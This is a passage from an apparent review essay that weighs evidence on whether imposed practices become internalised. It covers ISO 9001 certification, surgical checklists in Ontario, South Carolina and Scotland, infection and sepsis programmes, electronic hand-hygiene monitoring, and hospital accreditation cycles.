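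Researchers have not agreed on how to measure internalisation. In nine of the quantitative studies, they asked how far a firm used the requirements in its daily operations. In seven others, they rated how fully the firm had developed each requirement. Tarí and colleagues propose ten questionnaire items, divided between daily practice and continuous improvement. The improvement items measure internalisation more directly, since a firm can follow its written procedures every day without using them to identify problems.

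Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011), in *Internalization of ISO 9000*, worked from observation instead. The study covered eight Spanish organisations that had adopted the standard long before, and it drew on 65 interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees, 139 consultations in the field and 240 documents. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on what managers told them. Tarí and colleagues list seven aspects that emerged as important for daily use:

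- whether the organisation had reorganised its work around processes
- the involvement of middle managers
- the features of the documentation
- the qualifications and involvement of employees
- whether other improvements ran alongside the standard
- whether employees took an active part in audits
- how far the organisation had extended the ISO 9001 model

Someone who spends enough time in the building can check most of these, but a postal questionnaire is less reliable because a quality manager can easily claim them all.

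Boiral (2003), which also relied on interviews, distinguished quality enthusiasts, ceremonials and dissidents, and found that the effects on performance, staff and bureaucracy varied among the three groups. A factory might easily contain all three. In most surveys the quality manager or a senior colleague answers, and the quality manager is likely to be an enthusiast.

### Reasons for certification and depth of use

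In most surveys taken at one point in time, firms that seek certification for internal reasons use the standard more deeply and benefit more from it. *The roles of firms' motives in affecting the outcomes of ISO 9000* (Prajogo, 2011) reports a survey of 328 middle and senior managers responsible for quality systems in certified Australian firms. Internal motives were associated with fuller implementation and better operational performance, while external motives had no significant relationship with performance.

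Prajogo also tested whether motives changed how much firms gained from implementing the standard. Firms that implemented more of it performed better, and this link was stronger where inside motives were strong. Outside motives weakened it. So if two firms implemented the standard equally thoroughly, the one that did it mainly for its customers might gain less. A possible reason is that such a firm designs its procedures and directs its effort to satisfy auditors. This would closely resemble Bromley and Powell's means-ends decoupling.

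Nair and Prajogo (2009) surveyed 281 certified manufacturing and service organisations, also in Australia, and found that both outside pressure and internal need led firms to take up the practices behind the standard. This seems to contradict the usual finding, and suggests that a firm pushed into certification by its customers can end up using the standard in earnest. Firms that used the practices more deeply also tended to perform better.

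The two Australian results are compatible because they concern different steps. Nair and Prajogo found that outside pressure can increase use of a practice. In a later survey, Prajogo found that pressure does not directly improve performance and reduces what a firm gains from a given amount of use. Together, the results suggest that a customer's demand can more easily get people to carry out the practice than to benefit from it.

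Other studies in Tarí and colleagues' review describe how outside pressure might lead to internalisation. Jang and Lin (2008) found that external motives affected adoption through internal ones. For example, a supplier might seek the certificate to keep a contract, notice during the preparations that nobody knows why one batch in 20 fails, and then want the system for its own sake. Christmann and Taylor (2006) identified frequent customer audits as something that helps firms use the standard more fully. Factories in Guangdong also improved when buyers kept returning to check.

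Boiral and Roy (2007) divided firms into four groups by the strength of their internal and external reasons for certification. Firms with weak reasons of both kinds were particularly at risk of bureaucratic problems. This suggests that a firm under strong pressure from customers may fare better than one that became certified without much reason.

### The same Spanish organisations twelve years later

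Allur and colleagues surveyed 110 organisations in 1999 that had adopted ISO 9001 early in its spread through Spain, and returned to them in 2011. Previous research gave good reason to expect that organisations which had sought the certificate to improve would use the standard more deeply and benefit more from it.

Early adopters with internal motives did not use ISO 9001 more in their daily work than other adopters, or benefit more from it. Over the long run, however, organisations that used the standard more in their daily work did benefit more.

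This is fairly encouraging for anyone who imposes a process on others, because it suggests that an organisation that starts for the wrong reasons can later change them, and that what it does over the following decade matters more. Allur and colleagues describe adoption as a dynamic process in which the certification bodies play an important part. In twelve years an organisation may see the same auditors many times, replace its managing director and lose most of the people who remember why it wanted the certificate, which is the kind of turnover that changed the budget agency.

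The study can't show that any of these things caused deeper use. Allur and colleagues found that motives did not distinguish deep users from shallow ones. That would also happen if motives had never made much difference, so it doesn't show that organisations under outside pressure caught up with others that had begun ahead of them.

### Why the surveys disagree

Managers' memories are one likely source of the disagreement. In a survey taken at a single point in time, managers report why their firm sought certification, sometimes many years earlier. Those whose quality system now works well may remember wanting improvement, while those whose system is little used may remember pressure from a customer. The survey would then show a link between internal motives and thorough use of the system even if the original motives had no effect. Allur and colleagues reduced this problem by questioning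 organisations in 1999 as well as in 2011, although by 1999 managers were already recalling a past decision.

In surveys, the same person also tends to answer every question. Prajogo's respondents were responsible for their firm's quality system, and they reported on why the firm had adopted it, how well they had carried it out and how the firm had performed. Respondents who are proud of their work will probably give high marks throughout, while those who resent it may give low ones, producing a correlation that is partly due to mood. Financial accounts, which Corredor and Goñi used, avoid this problem, but they can't show what staff do each day.

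Survival can distort the results in the other direction. Suppose that 100 firms seek the certificate to improve and another 100 because a customer insists. After some years, 60 firms in the first group and 30 in the second use the standard every day. All the daily users keep the certificate, but nine in ten of the others drop it, go out of business or stop answering surveys. A researcher who surveys the remaining firms would find daily use in 60 of 64 firms (94%) in the first group and 30 of 37 (81%) in the second, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of the original 30.

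Such losses could easily occur over twelve years, and a survey of only 110 organisations could miss a modest difference. The Spanish result therefore does not prove that motives are irrelevant. The organisations were also all early adopters, whose motives may have varied less than those of a mixture of early and late adopters.

According to Tarí and colleagues, Cai and Jun (2018) argue that a firm with an effective quality system may gain little from ISO 9001 even if it adopts the standard for internal reasons. For example, a well-run machine-tool company that documents what it already does has little room to improve, so it would show smaller gains than a disorganised competitor whose biggest customer forced it to write down its procedures for the first time.

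The evidence that daily use of the standard brings benefits is more consistent than the evidence on motives. Both the surveys at one point in time and the Spanish survey across twelve years linked daily use to benefits. In several of the studies that Tarí and colleagues reviewed, deeper use improved operations, for instance by reducing defects or costs, and this then improved business results. Some of the causation may run the other way, because profitable firms can afford the training that makes the standard easier to use. Tarí and colleagues also acknowledge that training and a culture of quality may be results of daily use as well as causes of it.

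### One certificate in two engineering divisions

Parts of the same organisation can treat a standard differently, but surveys usually give each organisation a single score, which hides such differences. Sandholtz (2012) compared two engineering divisions that shared an ISO 9001 certificate and found that one worked by the standard, while in the other it stayed separate from the engineering work.

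The two divisions shared a certificate and both faced outside demand for certification, so the causes of the difference between them must lie closer to the work. In research on other firms, Tarí and colleagues note that weak involvement by managers, or managers who lack the power to change how people work, may go with a gap between what a firm professes and what it does. Heras-Saizarbitoria's list likewise includes middle managers and employees. An engineer who helped to write the design review procedure is more likely to use it than one who received it from the quality department.

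A buyer relying on the certificate could not have known which division was designing its parts. The large surveys have the same problem, because such a company's score would have depended on who answered the questionnaire.

### Firms that give up the certificate

Certified firms still face repeated audits and customers who ask for the certificate, even if they use ISO 9001 deeply. Firms that drop the certificate offer a better test of whether the practice lasts without that pressure.

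Researchers know much less about firms that have given up ISO 9001 certification than about certified ones. Delfino's *A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (2024) describes three stages leading to withdrawal. If firms withdraw in stages, some that still hold a certificate are already in the process of leaving, so counting certificates overstates how many firms are committed to the standard.

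Firms may also give up certification for opposite reasons. One may drop the certificate because its staff never used the system and the last customer to require it has gone. In another, staff may review designs and trace faults so routinely that the auditor's visit adds only expense. To find out which has happened, a researcher would have to return a few years later and check whether anyone still keeps the records and acts on them.

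## Surgical checklists and infection programmes, chosen and imposed

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison of chosen and imposed practices than factories or certified firms do. Since about 2008, hospitals in several countries have adopted the same short lists of safety steps, some through voluntary programmes and others because a government required it. Researchers counted deaths or infections before and after adoption, which mainly shows whether patients benefited. There is less evidence on whether staff carried out the steps or came to value them, and most of it comes from observers and interviews.

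### What a surgical checklist asks of a team

The World Health Organization launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site. They also check for allergies and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, is working. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

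Anyone in the room can verify some checklist items, such as the sponge count, but others depend on people talking to each other. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a surgeon whose anaesthetist used to sit through whole operations in silence behind a raised screen. The anaesthetist found that harder once he had to speak at the start. But a nurse can tick the box for introductions even if nobody was listening.

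### The eight-hospital pilot

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. At each hospital, a local researcher led the project with management's support. The researchers recorded results for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist within a month, and then followed 3,955 more. The rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

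The study's main weakness was the lack of a comparison group, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the improvement. The teams also knew they were being studied, which may have made them work more carefully (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement remained when Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether a data collector was in the room, but the teams knew about the study even when no collector was present.

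At one hospital it is fairly clear how the checklist could have helped, because the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. Its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although it carried out all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Better communication, which nobody measured, may account for the fall, but so may extra attention or chance.

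### Ontario's reporting requirement

Governments acted quickly on the pilot. England and Wales required every hospital to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. In Canada, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The ministry required only the report, but a hospital that reported low use could expect questions.

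Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 procedures. They compared outcomes over three months before each hospital introduced the checklist with outcomes over a three-month period starting three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

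Hospitals reported that teams used the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded its use. In an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted figures this high. The study's main weakness is that it has no independent record of what teams did, so readers cannot tell whether the checklist failed to help or teams did not use it properly.

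In a response published by Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada criticised the study's methods and worried that its publication would harm patients. They had a stake in the outcome, but a simple before-and-after comparison over such short periods can easily miss a modest benefit.

### South Carolina's voluntary programme

By March 2011, all 65 hospitals that performed surgery in South Carolina had agreed to introduce the checklist through a voluntary programme. Its twelve steps included forming a team of clinicians and executives, adapting the checklist to local needs, trying it on a small scale and coaching staff in its use. Sixty-four hospitals took part in at least one activity, but only 14 had completed the programme by December 2013.

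*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared these 14 with 44 other hospitals in the state. Among the hospitals that finished the programme, the adjusted rate of death within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the others it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated the difference between the two groups at 22%. Death rates in both groups had followed similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone.

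The main weakness is that the hospitals sorted themselves into the two groups by finishing or not finishing the programme. Singer and colleagues questioned the people who led the programme in each hospital and found that the engagement of senior managers most clearly distinguished hospitals reporting larger improvements from those reporting smaller ones. Only 24% of these leaders said that staff could easily find time for improvement projects. A hospital whose executives give staff that time may well be improving its nursing and intensive care too. The two groups' similar trends before 2011 can't rule this out, because an energetic new chief executive could have arrived that year.

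### What observers saw in operating theatres

Singer and colleagues also collected observations of 207 operations at ten of the South Carolina hospitals. Teams completed all 12 tracked items in only 13% of operations, and at least 80% of the items in 47%. They were more likely to complete the factual checks than the prompts for discussion.

People inside the hospitals described checklist use more favourably. Of the programme leaders, 63% said that all or most teams used the checklist at all three points in every or almost every operation. In a staff survey, 55% of doctors and 58% of other staff said that their whole team always stopped at all three points. These answers can be honest, since a team may stop three times and still skip items. But the observers worked at the same hospital as the teams they watched, and Singer and colleagues suspected that they missed poor teamwork or were reluctant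 to report it. Teams may also have done less of the checklist when nobody was observing them.

Other studies have also found incomplete use. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, where staff fully completed it in 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams completed all of it, but this is weak evidence that completing it saves lives, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items. Colorado's hospital association, medical society and main malpractice insurer jointly promoted a checklist. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that observers there found poor compliance, which differed between specialties.

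Decoupling was therefore also common among volunteers. South Carolina's 13% is lower than the Dutch 39%, although the two studies counted completion differently.

### Scotland's requirement with training and local leaders

Between 2008 and 2010, Scotland introduced the checklist in all its hospitals as part of a national safety programme. The programme was compulsory, but hospitals got much more help than Ontario's rules required. Local nurses or doctors led the work, staff received training, and hospitals met twice a year to compare methods. Charts in the operating suites showed how often each theatre used the checklist.

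Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, examined 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. The death rate fell from 0.76% to 0.46% over that period. It had hardly changed before 2008, and the 2014 rate was more than a third lower than the 0.72% or so expected if that earlier trend had continued. Death rates among patients who had no operation did not improve in the same way, which is evidence against the fall being due to a general improvement in hospital care.

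Every region of Scotland had the checklist, so none could serve as a comparison, and the programme also included work on surgical infections and blood clots. Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how well teams used the checklist. Three of them had worked on the original pilot and another was a senior official in the Scottish government, so these four had a stake in the result. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that requiring a checklist is enough to stop it working.

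| Hospitals | How the checklist arrived | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Research project with local leaders | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Compulsory public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, 14 that finished | Voluntary programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, 44 others | Voluntary programme, not finished | 3.50% | 3.71% |
| Scotland, all acute hospitals | Compulsory, with training | 0.76% | 0.46% |

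Only the changes in the rates can be compared, and only roughly. South Carolina's rates cover inpatients, for example, while more than 60% of Ontario's procedures were day surgery, which carries much less risk.

### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs or fluids, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The standard protection is a "bundle", a small set of practices that staff should follow for every patient. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, list the five practices that Michigan used:

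- wash hands properly
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant
- use full sterile barriers while inserting the line
- prefer the vein under the collarbone
- review lines and remove those that are no longer needed

Michigan's Keystone project introduced the bundle in more than 100 intensive care units. A university and the state hospital association led the project and brought the units together in regular calls and residential workshops. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*.

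The original project had no control group, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the effect was probably real. One study compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region and found that deaths in hospital fell further in the Keystone group, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals assigned to the programme improved faster than the general trend.

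A government agency ran England's version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. Almost all adult intensive care units took part, and by the end their infection rate was 1.48, close to Michigan's. But the units had joined in four groups at different times, and those still waiting to start improved as fast as those already in the programme. Infections acquired outside intensive care fell at the same rate, although the programme did not target them. The programme's own evaluation, *‘Matching Michigan’*, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend.

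Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. The programme transformed practice in one unit and boosted work already under way in five. In the other eleven, staff thought it had made little difference. Many saw it as one more order from the government, and a consultant said it "was dumped on top of us from above".

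Low impact did not necessarily mean poor hygiene. Staff knew and widely used the bundle in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme. England had required hospitals to report certain bloodstream infections since 2001 and strengthened inspection in 2006, and central-line bundles had been national policy since 2007. The first group of English units began with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, less than half Michigan's starting rate. The earlier requirements that staff resented may have helped to create these better habits, leaving Matching Michigan with less to improve. In that case, Michigan's larger fall in infections is weak evidence that choice works better than compulsion.

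Even so, staff in only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they were supposed to use the insertion checklist while putting in the line, and only two units did so consistently. One junior doctor described inserting lines with just a pair of gloves because the consultant worked that way and would allow nothing else.

Staff in the transformed unit had been shocked to discover how high its infection rate was. A young consultant there had senior nurses watch doctors insert lines and encouraged them to interrupt if they saw a mistake, even when the doctor was a consultant. In the boosted units, local leaders already valued good practice, and they used the programme's official status to persuade reluctant colleagues that such practice was now compulsory. Government backing gave the leaders more power over these colleagues, much as the recruits at the budget agency gained influence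 over officials who preferred discretion.

The researchers observed practice only at the time of their visits, so they could have missed later changes. One researcher had also been the programme's senior clinical lead, although this would more likely have biased him in its favour.

### New York's sepsis rules

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need treatment within hours. In 2013 New York State ordered hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating it. *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* describes the required steps. Within three hours, staff had to measure lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Within six hours, patients who needed them also had to receive fluids and drugs to raise their blood pressure.

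*Decoding Sepsis* cites a fall in the adjusted death rate from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months, among 91,357 patients in 183 hospitals. Kahn and colleagues (2019) found a larger fall in New York than in states without such a rule, so a national trend is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. This is the best evidence against the view that imposed procedures are followed only on paper.

Fuller use of the bundle can't account for the whole improvement, though. The share of patients who received the complete three-hour bundle rose from 53.4% to 64.7%, or about 11 more patients per 100. At the earlier death rate, about three of those 11 would have died, so even saving all three would not explain 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Hospitals may have treated patients faster even where they missed a step. They may also have started to recognise milder cases, which lowers the death rate without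 saving anyone. Even after the improvement, fewer than a third of patients received the full six-hour bundle.

Since October 2015, a federal rule has required American hospitals to report how closely they follow a similar sepsis bundle, known as SEP-1, with less encouraging results. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing jumped when the requirement began, but antibiotic use continued its earlier rise, and the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not change. A review cited in *Sepsis* found that SEP-1 could require up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for one patient. The hospitals did more of what SEP-1 measured without visible benefit to patients, which looks like means-ends decoupling.

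Recent studies of programmes that hospitals chose for themselves report large improvements, but their designs are weaker than those of the best studies of mandates. In *Decoding Sepsis*, a hospital reports that the death rate among its sepsis patients fell from 26.5% to 13.6% over 16 years. The share admitted to intensive care also fell, from 58% to 24%, which may mean the later patients were less ill. *Implementation of a Sepsis Code Protocol at an Academic Institution in Colombia* reports that a hospital's death rate fell from 22.5% to 13.4% after it introduced a sepsis protocol, but the study used earlier patients as its comparison group. *Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Deng, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also used a before-and-after design, for a nurse-led project in five intensive care units.

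### How much of the difference a mandate explains

The Ontario and South Carolina studies counted different hospitals, so the contrast between their results does not by itself show that compulsion failed and choice succeeded. The Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province, even reluctant ones. South Carolina's 22% comes from comparing hospitals that finished the voluntary programme with those that didn't. A comparable figure for South Carolina would have to count every hospital that was invited.

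The 14 hospitals that finished performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. A rough calculation, weighting these hospitals at 40% and the rest at 60%, shows the combined death rate falling from about 3.45% to 3.36%. That is a relative fall of less than 3%, compared with about 8% in Ontario. Neither figure isolates the effect of the checklist, and deaths in South Carolina might have risen without the programme. But across all hospitals, the voluntary programme has no clear advantage over the compulsory one.

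Ontario's checklists may also have had a modest benefit. The best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out an effect as large as in the pilot, where deaths almost halved, but not a fall of 10%, which in Ontario would mean more than 70 fewer deaths every three months. The pilot's result was less certain in its four hospitals in high-income countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

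Some Ontario hospitals introduced the checklist as early as June 2008, well before public reporting began, while others waited until 2010. Urbach and colleagues expected the early adopters to be keener, but the checklist had no more effect in their hospitals than in the later ones. The adoption date is only a rough guide to enthusiasm, a problem that also affects studies of quality management. Still, if compulsion had made the checklist less effective, the early adopters should have done better.

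Training and local leadership may better explain the difference, since Scotland and the 14 South Carolina hospitals had both. But almost all the Ontario hospitals also ran a special or educational programme when they introduced the checklist, so the difference would have to be in how thorough the training was. Training also doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which surgical teams received training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, although infections after bowel surgery fell by about half.

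The mandate therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between the celebrated voluntary programmes and the disappointing compulsory ones. Much of the rest comes from which hospitals the researchers counted, how much room those hospitals had to improve and whether anyone senior took charge locally. No study randomly assigned hospitals to be ordered or invited to take part, so the mandate could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

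The effect of outside pressure may depend more on what an authority requires than on whether it requires anything. Ontario required hospitals to report the percentage of operations that used the checklist, and within months they were reporting figures close to 100%. Under SEP-1, hospitals had to document their care, and they ordered more of the tests that the measure counted. Scotland also counted how often theatres used the checklist, but it posted the results on the wall of the operating suite, where the teams could see whether they were true.

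## Hospital inspections and hand-washing monitors

The checklist researchers had no record of what surgical teams did when no observer was in the room. Hand-washing is easier to study because sensors in soap or sanitiser dispensers can count every use, and can keep counting after managers stop tracking individual staff. Hospital inspections have known dates, so researchers can compare the periods before, during and after them. Studies of both come closest to showing whether staff keep to a required practice once the person checking has left.

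Hospital staff can clean their hands much more often when someone is watching. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a São Paulo intensive care unit saw staff clean their hands on 56% of the required occasions in one phase and 65% in another. An electronic system that counted around the clock with no observer present recorded 40%. Some of the gap may come from nights and busy periods that the human observers missed, and the system covered only two rooms.

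### Badges that recorded who washed

A nurse may need to wash their hands up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift, according to an official American estimate cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, and hospital staff often miss more than half of these occasions. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied an attempt to raise compliance by tracking individuals. Caregivers wore badges with radio tags, supplied by Proventix. In a Proventix system described in ECRI's *Evaluation* (2018), communication units in and near patient areas count the occasions when a badge wearer should wash, and sensors in the dispensers record when the wearer does. Dividing washes by occasions gives a rate for each person, which managers can check by the hour or by the month.

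The study tracked more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals, covering about 20 million occasions for hand-washing over periods of up to three and a half years. Because the units started tracking on different dates, Staats and colleagues could separate its effect from general trends and public campaigns. Workers without badges did not change their habits.

Before tracking began, staff used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times per bed per day. At launch the figure jumped to 46, a rise of 62%. It kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking. Staats and colleagues calculated that at this rate of decline, use would take ten years to return to its level before tracking. By these figures alone, the badges worked well, though their effect weakened over time.

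Nine units then stopped tracking individuals but left the dispenser counters running. Before the study, their staff had used the dispensers 35 times per bed per day, more than the average unit. After the tracking ended, they used them 28.4 times, 19% less than before the study. Because 28.4 was also the original average for all 71 units, comparing those two averages would wrongly suggest that use had only returned to its earlier level.

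Suppose staff on a 20-bed ward wash their hands 35 times per bed each day before badge tracking begins, or 700 times in total. If tracking adds 17.6 washes per bed, the average increase at launch, the total rises to 1,052. When tracking ends, it falls to 568, which is 132 fewer than before tracking began.

### Whether monitoring weakened staff's own reasons

The usual explanation for a fall below the starting level is motivation crowding-out, in which outside control weakens a person's own reasons for doing something. Graichen, Stingl and colleagues describe the same pattern in research on rewards, where people may be less motivated after a reward ends than before it began. On this explanation, a nurse at first washes her hands to protect patients, but once she wears a badge, she washes them because her manager will see the figures. When she stops wearing the badge, her original reason is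 weaker than before.

Dai gave this explanation in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, but added that the team had no data on the underlying psychology. Nobody had measured caregivers' reasons for washing their hands before, during or after the tracking. The dispenser counts are therefore consistent with crowding-out but don't show that it happened.

Fatigue affects hand-washing. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of time at work and time off from work*, found that compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to 35% in the last, and fell further in more intense shifts. But because nurses were also tired before the badges arrived, fatigue could explain the lower level afterwards only if the work in those nine units had become harder, for instance through staff shortages.

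Forgetting and the loss of feedback have a similar limitation. Both can explain why the improvement disappeared, but not why hand-washing fell below its level before the badges. If the badges had served mainly as a reminder, staff would forget more often without them, but there is no obvious reason why they would forget more often than before they had ever worn one. Staff also had no individual figures before the study, so losing them would only return staff to their original position. Both explanations suggest that three years of extra washing had not become a habit.

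Lost feedback could explain more if managers had dropped earlier reminders or checks, such as a senior nurse reminding people to wash or a monthly check by the infection-control team, because the badges made them unnecessary. Switching the badges off would then leave staff with less feedback than they had before the badges, and washing would fall below its old level even if nurses cared about patients as much as ever. Staff may also take the end of tracking as a sign that management no longer considers hand-washing important.

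Only nine units stopped using the system, and they were not randomly assigned to do so. A hospital in financial trouble might cancel the system and cut nursing posts in the same year, or a new manager might have little interest in infection control. The starting figure may also have been too high. In the study as a whole, it came from the 17 days before tracking began, when staff may already have known about the new system and been washing their hands more carefully than usual.

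Crowding-out is therefore plausible but unproven. But units with stronger norms for hand-washing, where staff presumably had more reasons of their own to wash, gained more from the badges than units with weaker norms. Outside control and inner commitment seem to have worked together while the tracking lasted. Crowding-out might still become visible after the tracking ends, but this result counts against the idea that monitoring committed staff is pointless or insulting.

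The slow decline after the twentieth month needs a different explanation, because the badges were still in use. People may get used to being watched. In a randomised trial of another device, *Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance*, compliance fell from 73.5% in the first month to 56.6% in the last, although the same auditors kept coming. The researchers suggested that staff had grown used to them. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto where researchers ran a monitoring system for four weeks at a time, at six-month intervals. Dispenser use rose when monitoring began, fell as it continued, and recovered when the next period began, apparently because the new start restored some of the attention lost under continuous monitoring.

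A hospital could also keep the system permanently. Genovesi (2026), in *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients*, reports that infections in 25 hospitals using one company's system were about 47% lower in 2024 than before they installed it. Genovesi works for the company, and the comparison includes only its clients, so the figure is probably too favourable. Patients benefit from clean hands whatever the nurse's motive, but the lack of internalisation becomes a problem when the hospital wants to stop paying for the system, or when staff face a risk that it doesn't monitor.

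### The year before an accreditation survey and the years after

Accreditation inspections are far less frequent than reports from hand-washing badges. Joint Commission International, a non-profit body that accredits hospitals outside the United States, sends a team every three years to observe the hospital's work, interview staff and read patients' records. Hospitals know when the team is coming. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, followed a 150-bed private hospital in Abu Dhabi from a year before its December 2009 inspection to three years after it.

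The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. Each month, doctors checked a random sample of patient records against 23 measures, such as whether staff had assessed a patient's pain or completed the consent form for an anaesthetic. The researchers averaged the measures into one monthly score, then fitted one straight line to the scores from before the survey and another to the scores from after it. If the second line starts lower than the first one ended, compliance dropped when the inspectors left, and if it also slopes downwards, compliance kept falling in the months that followed.

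The calculation fits in one equation:

score = starting level + (b₁ × months since the start) + b₂ + (b₃ × months since the survey)

The last two terms apply only after the survey. The coefficient b₁ is the monthly rise before the survey, b₂ is the immediate change after it, and b₃ is the change in slope. The estimates were 2.19, −3.95 and −2.16. Compliance therefore rose by about 2.2 points a month before the survey and fell by about four points just after it. It then stayed practically flat, because the later slope is the sum of b₁ and b₃, which is 0.03 points a month.

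Devkaran and O'Farrell had expected a sharper reversal. In their account of the accreditation "life cycle", staff relax once they have the certificate and turn to work they neglected while preparing. This happened, but the hospital kept most of its gains. In a further analysis of the hospital, *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015), they put compliance three years later at roughly 90%, about 20 points higher than at the start of 2009.

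Individual measures varied more than the average suggests. Compliance with the time-out, the pause in which a surgical team confirms the patient and the operation, began at about 26%, rose by 7.5 percentage points a month, then fell by 15 points after the survey. A hospital that failed the standard on safe surgery would have failed the whole survey, so everyone had a strong reason to improve compliance in time. Seven of the 27 measures in the 2015 analysis got significantly worse immediately after the inspectors left. The death rate did not change significantly at any stage.

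*Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, a later study by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, covered a 650-bed public hospital over eight years and three surveys, in 2008, 2011 and 2014. Average compliance was 89.2% before the first survey and 95.2%, 96.3% and 97.4% after the first, second and third. Monthly results also became more consistent. Compliance rose markedly before the first survey, but there was no comparable rise before the second and third, and no significant drop after them.

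The most encouraging detail is that staff did not rush to catch up in 2011 and 2014, which they would have had to do if they had let standards slip between visits. Devkaran and colleagues also cite two studies, one Australian and one Danish, in which inspectors who came unannounced found no more breaches than those who had given notice. One would expect this if hospitals had made the standards part of ordinary work.

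Other explanations remain. A hospital that already scores 95% can't raise its score much, so a rush before a survey would barely show. Both scores came mainly from patient records, and a nurse can complete a pain assessment on paper without asking the patient much. Staff were also observed between surveys. Joint Commission International did no monitoring at the first hospital in those three years, but the hospital's own auditors checked records every month, and at the larger hospital everyone knew that the inspectors would be back. Neither study had a comparison hospital, and in 2014 Devkaran worked in the quality department of the group that ran the first hospital.

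The wider research gives more reason for caution. *The effect of certification and accreditation on quality management (2014)*, a study of 73 European hospitals, found that accreditation was associated with stronger clinical leadership and patient-safety systems, but not with better clinical practice. *Hospital accreditation (2023)*, a review of earlier reviews, began by noting that the evidence of any effect was still contested despite a growing body of research.

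A colleague or auditor may notice a missing consent form weeks later, but a missed hand-wash leaves no record, so once the sensors no longer identify individuals, nobody can tell who skipped it. Staff may therefore keep up the paperwork after an inspection because many people inside the hospital still check it, even if few of them value it for its own sake.

### Deaths during unannounced inspection weeks

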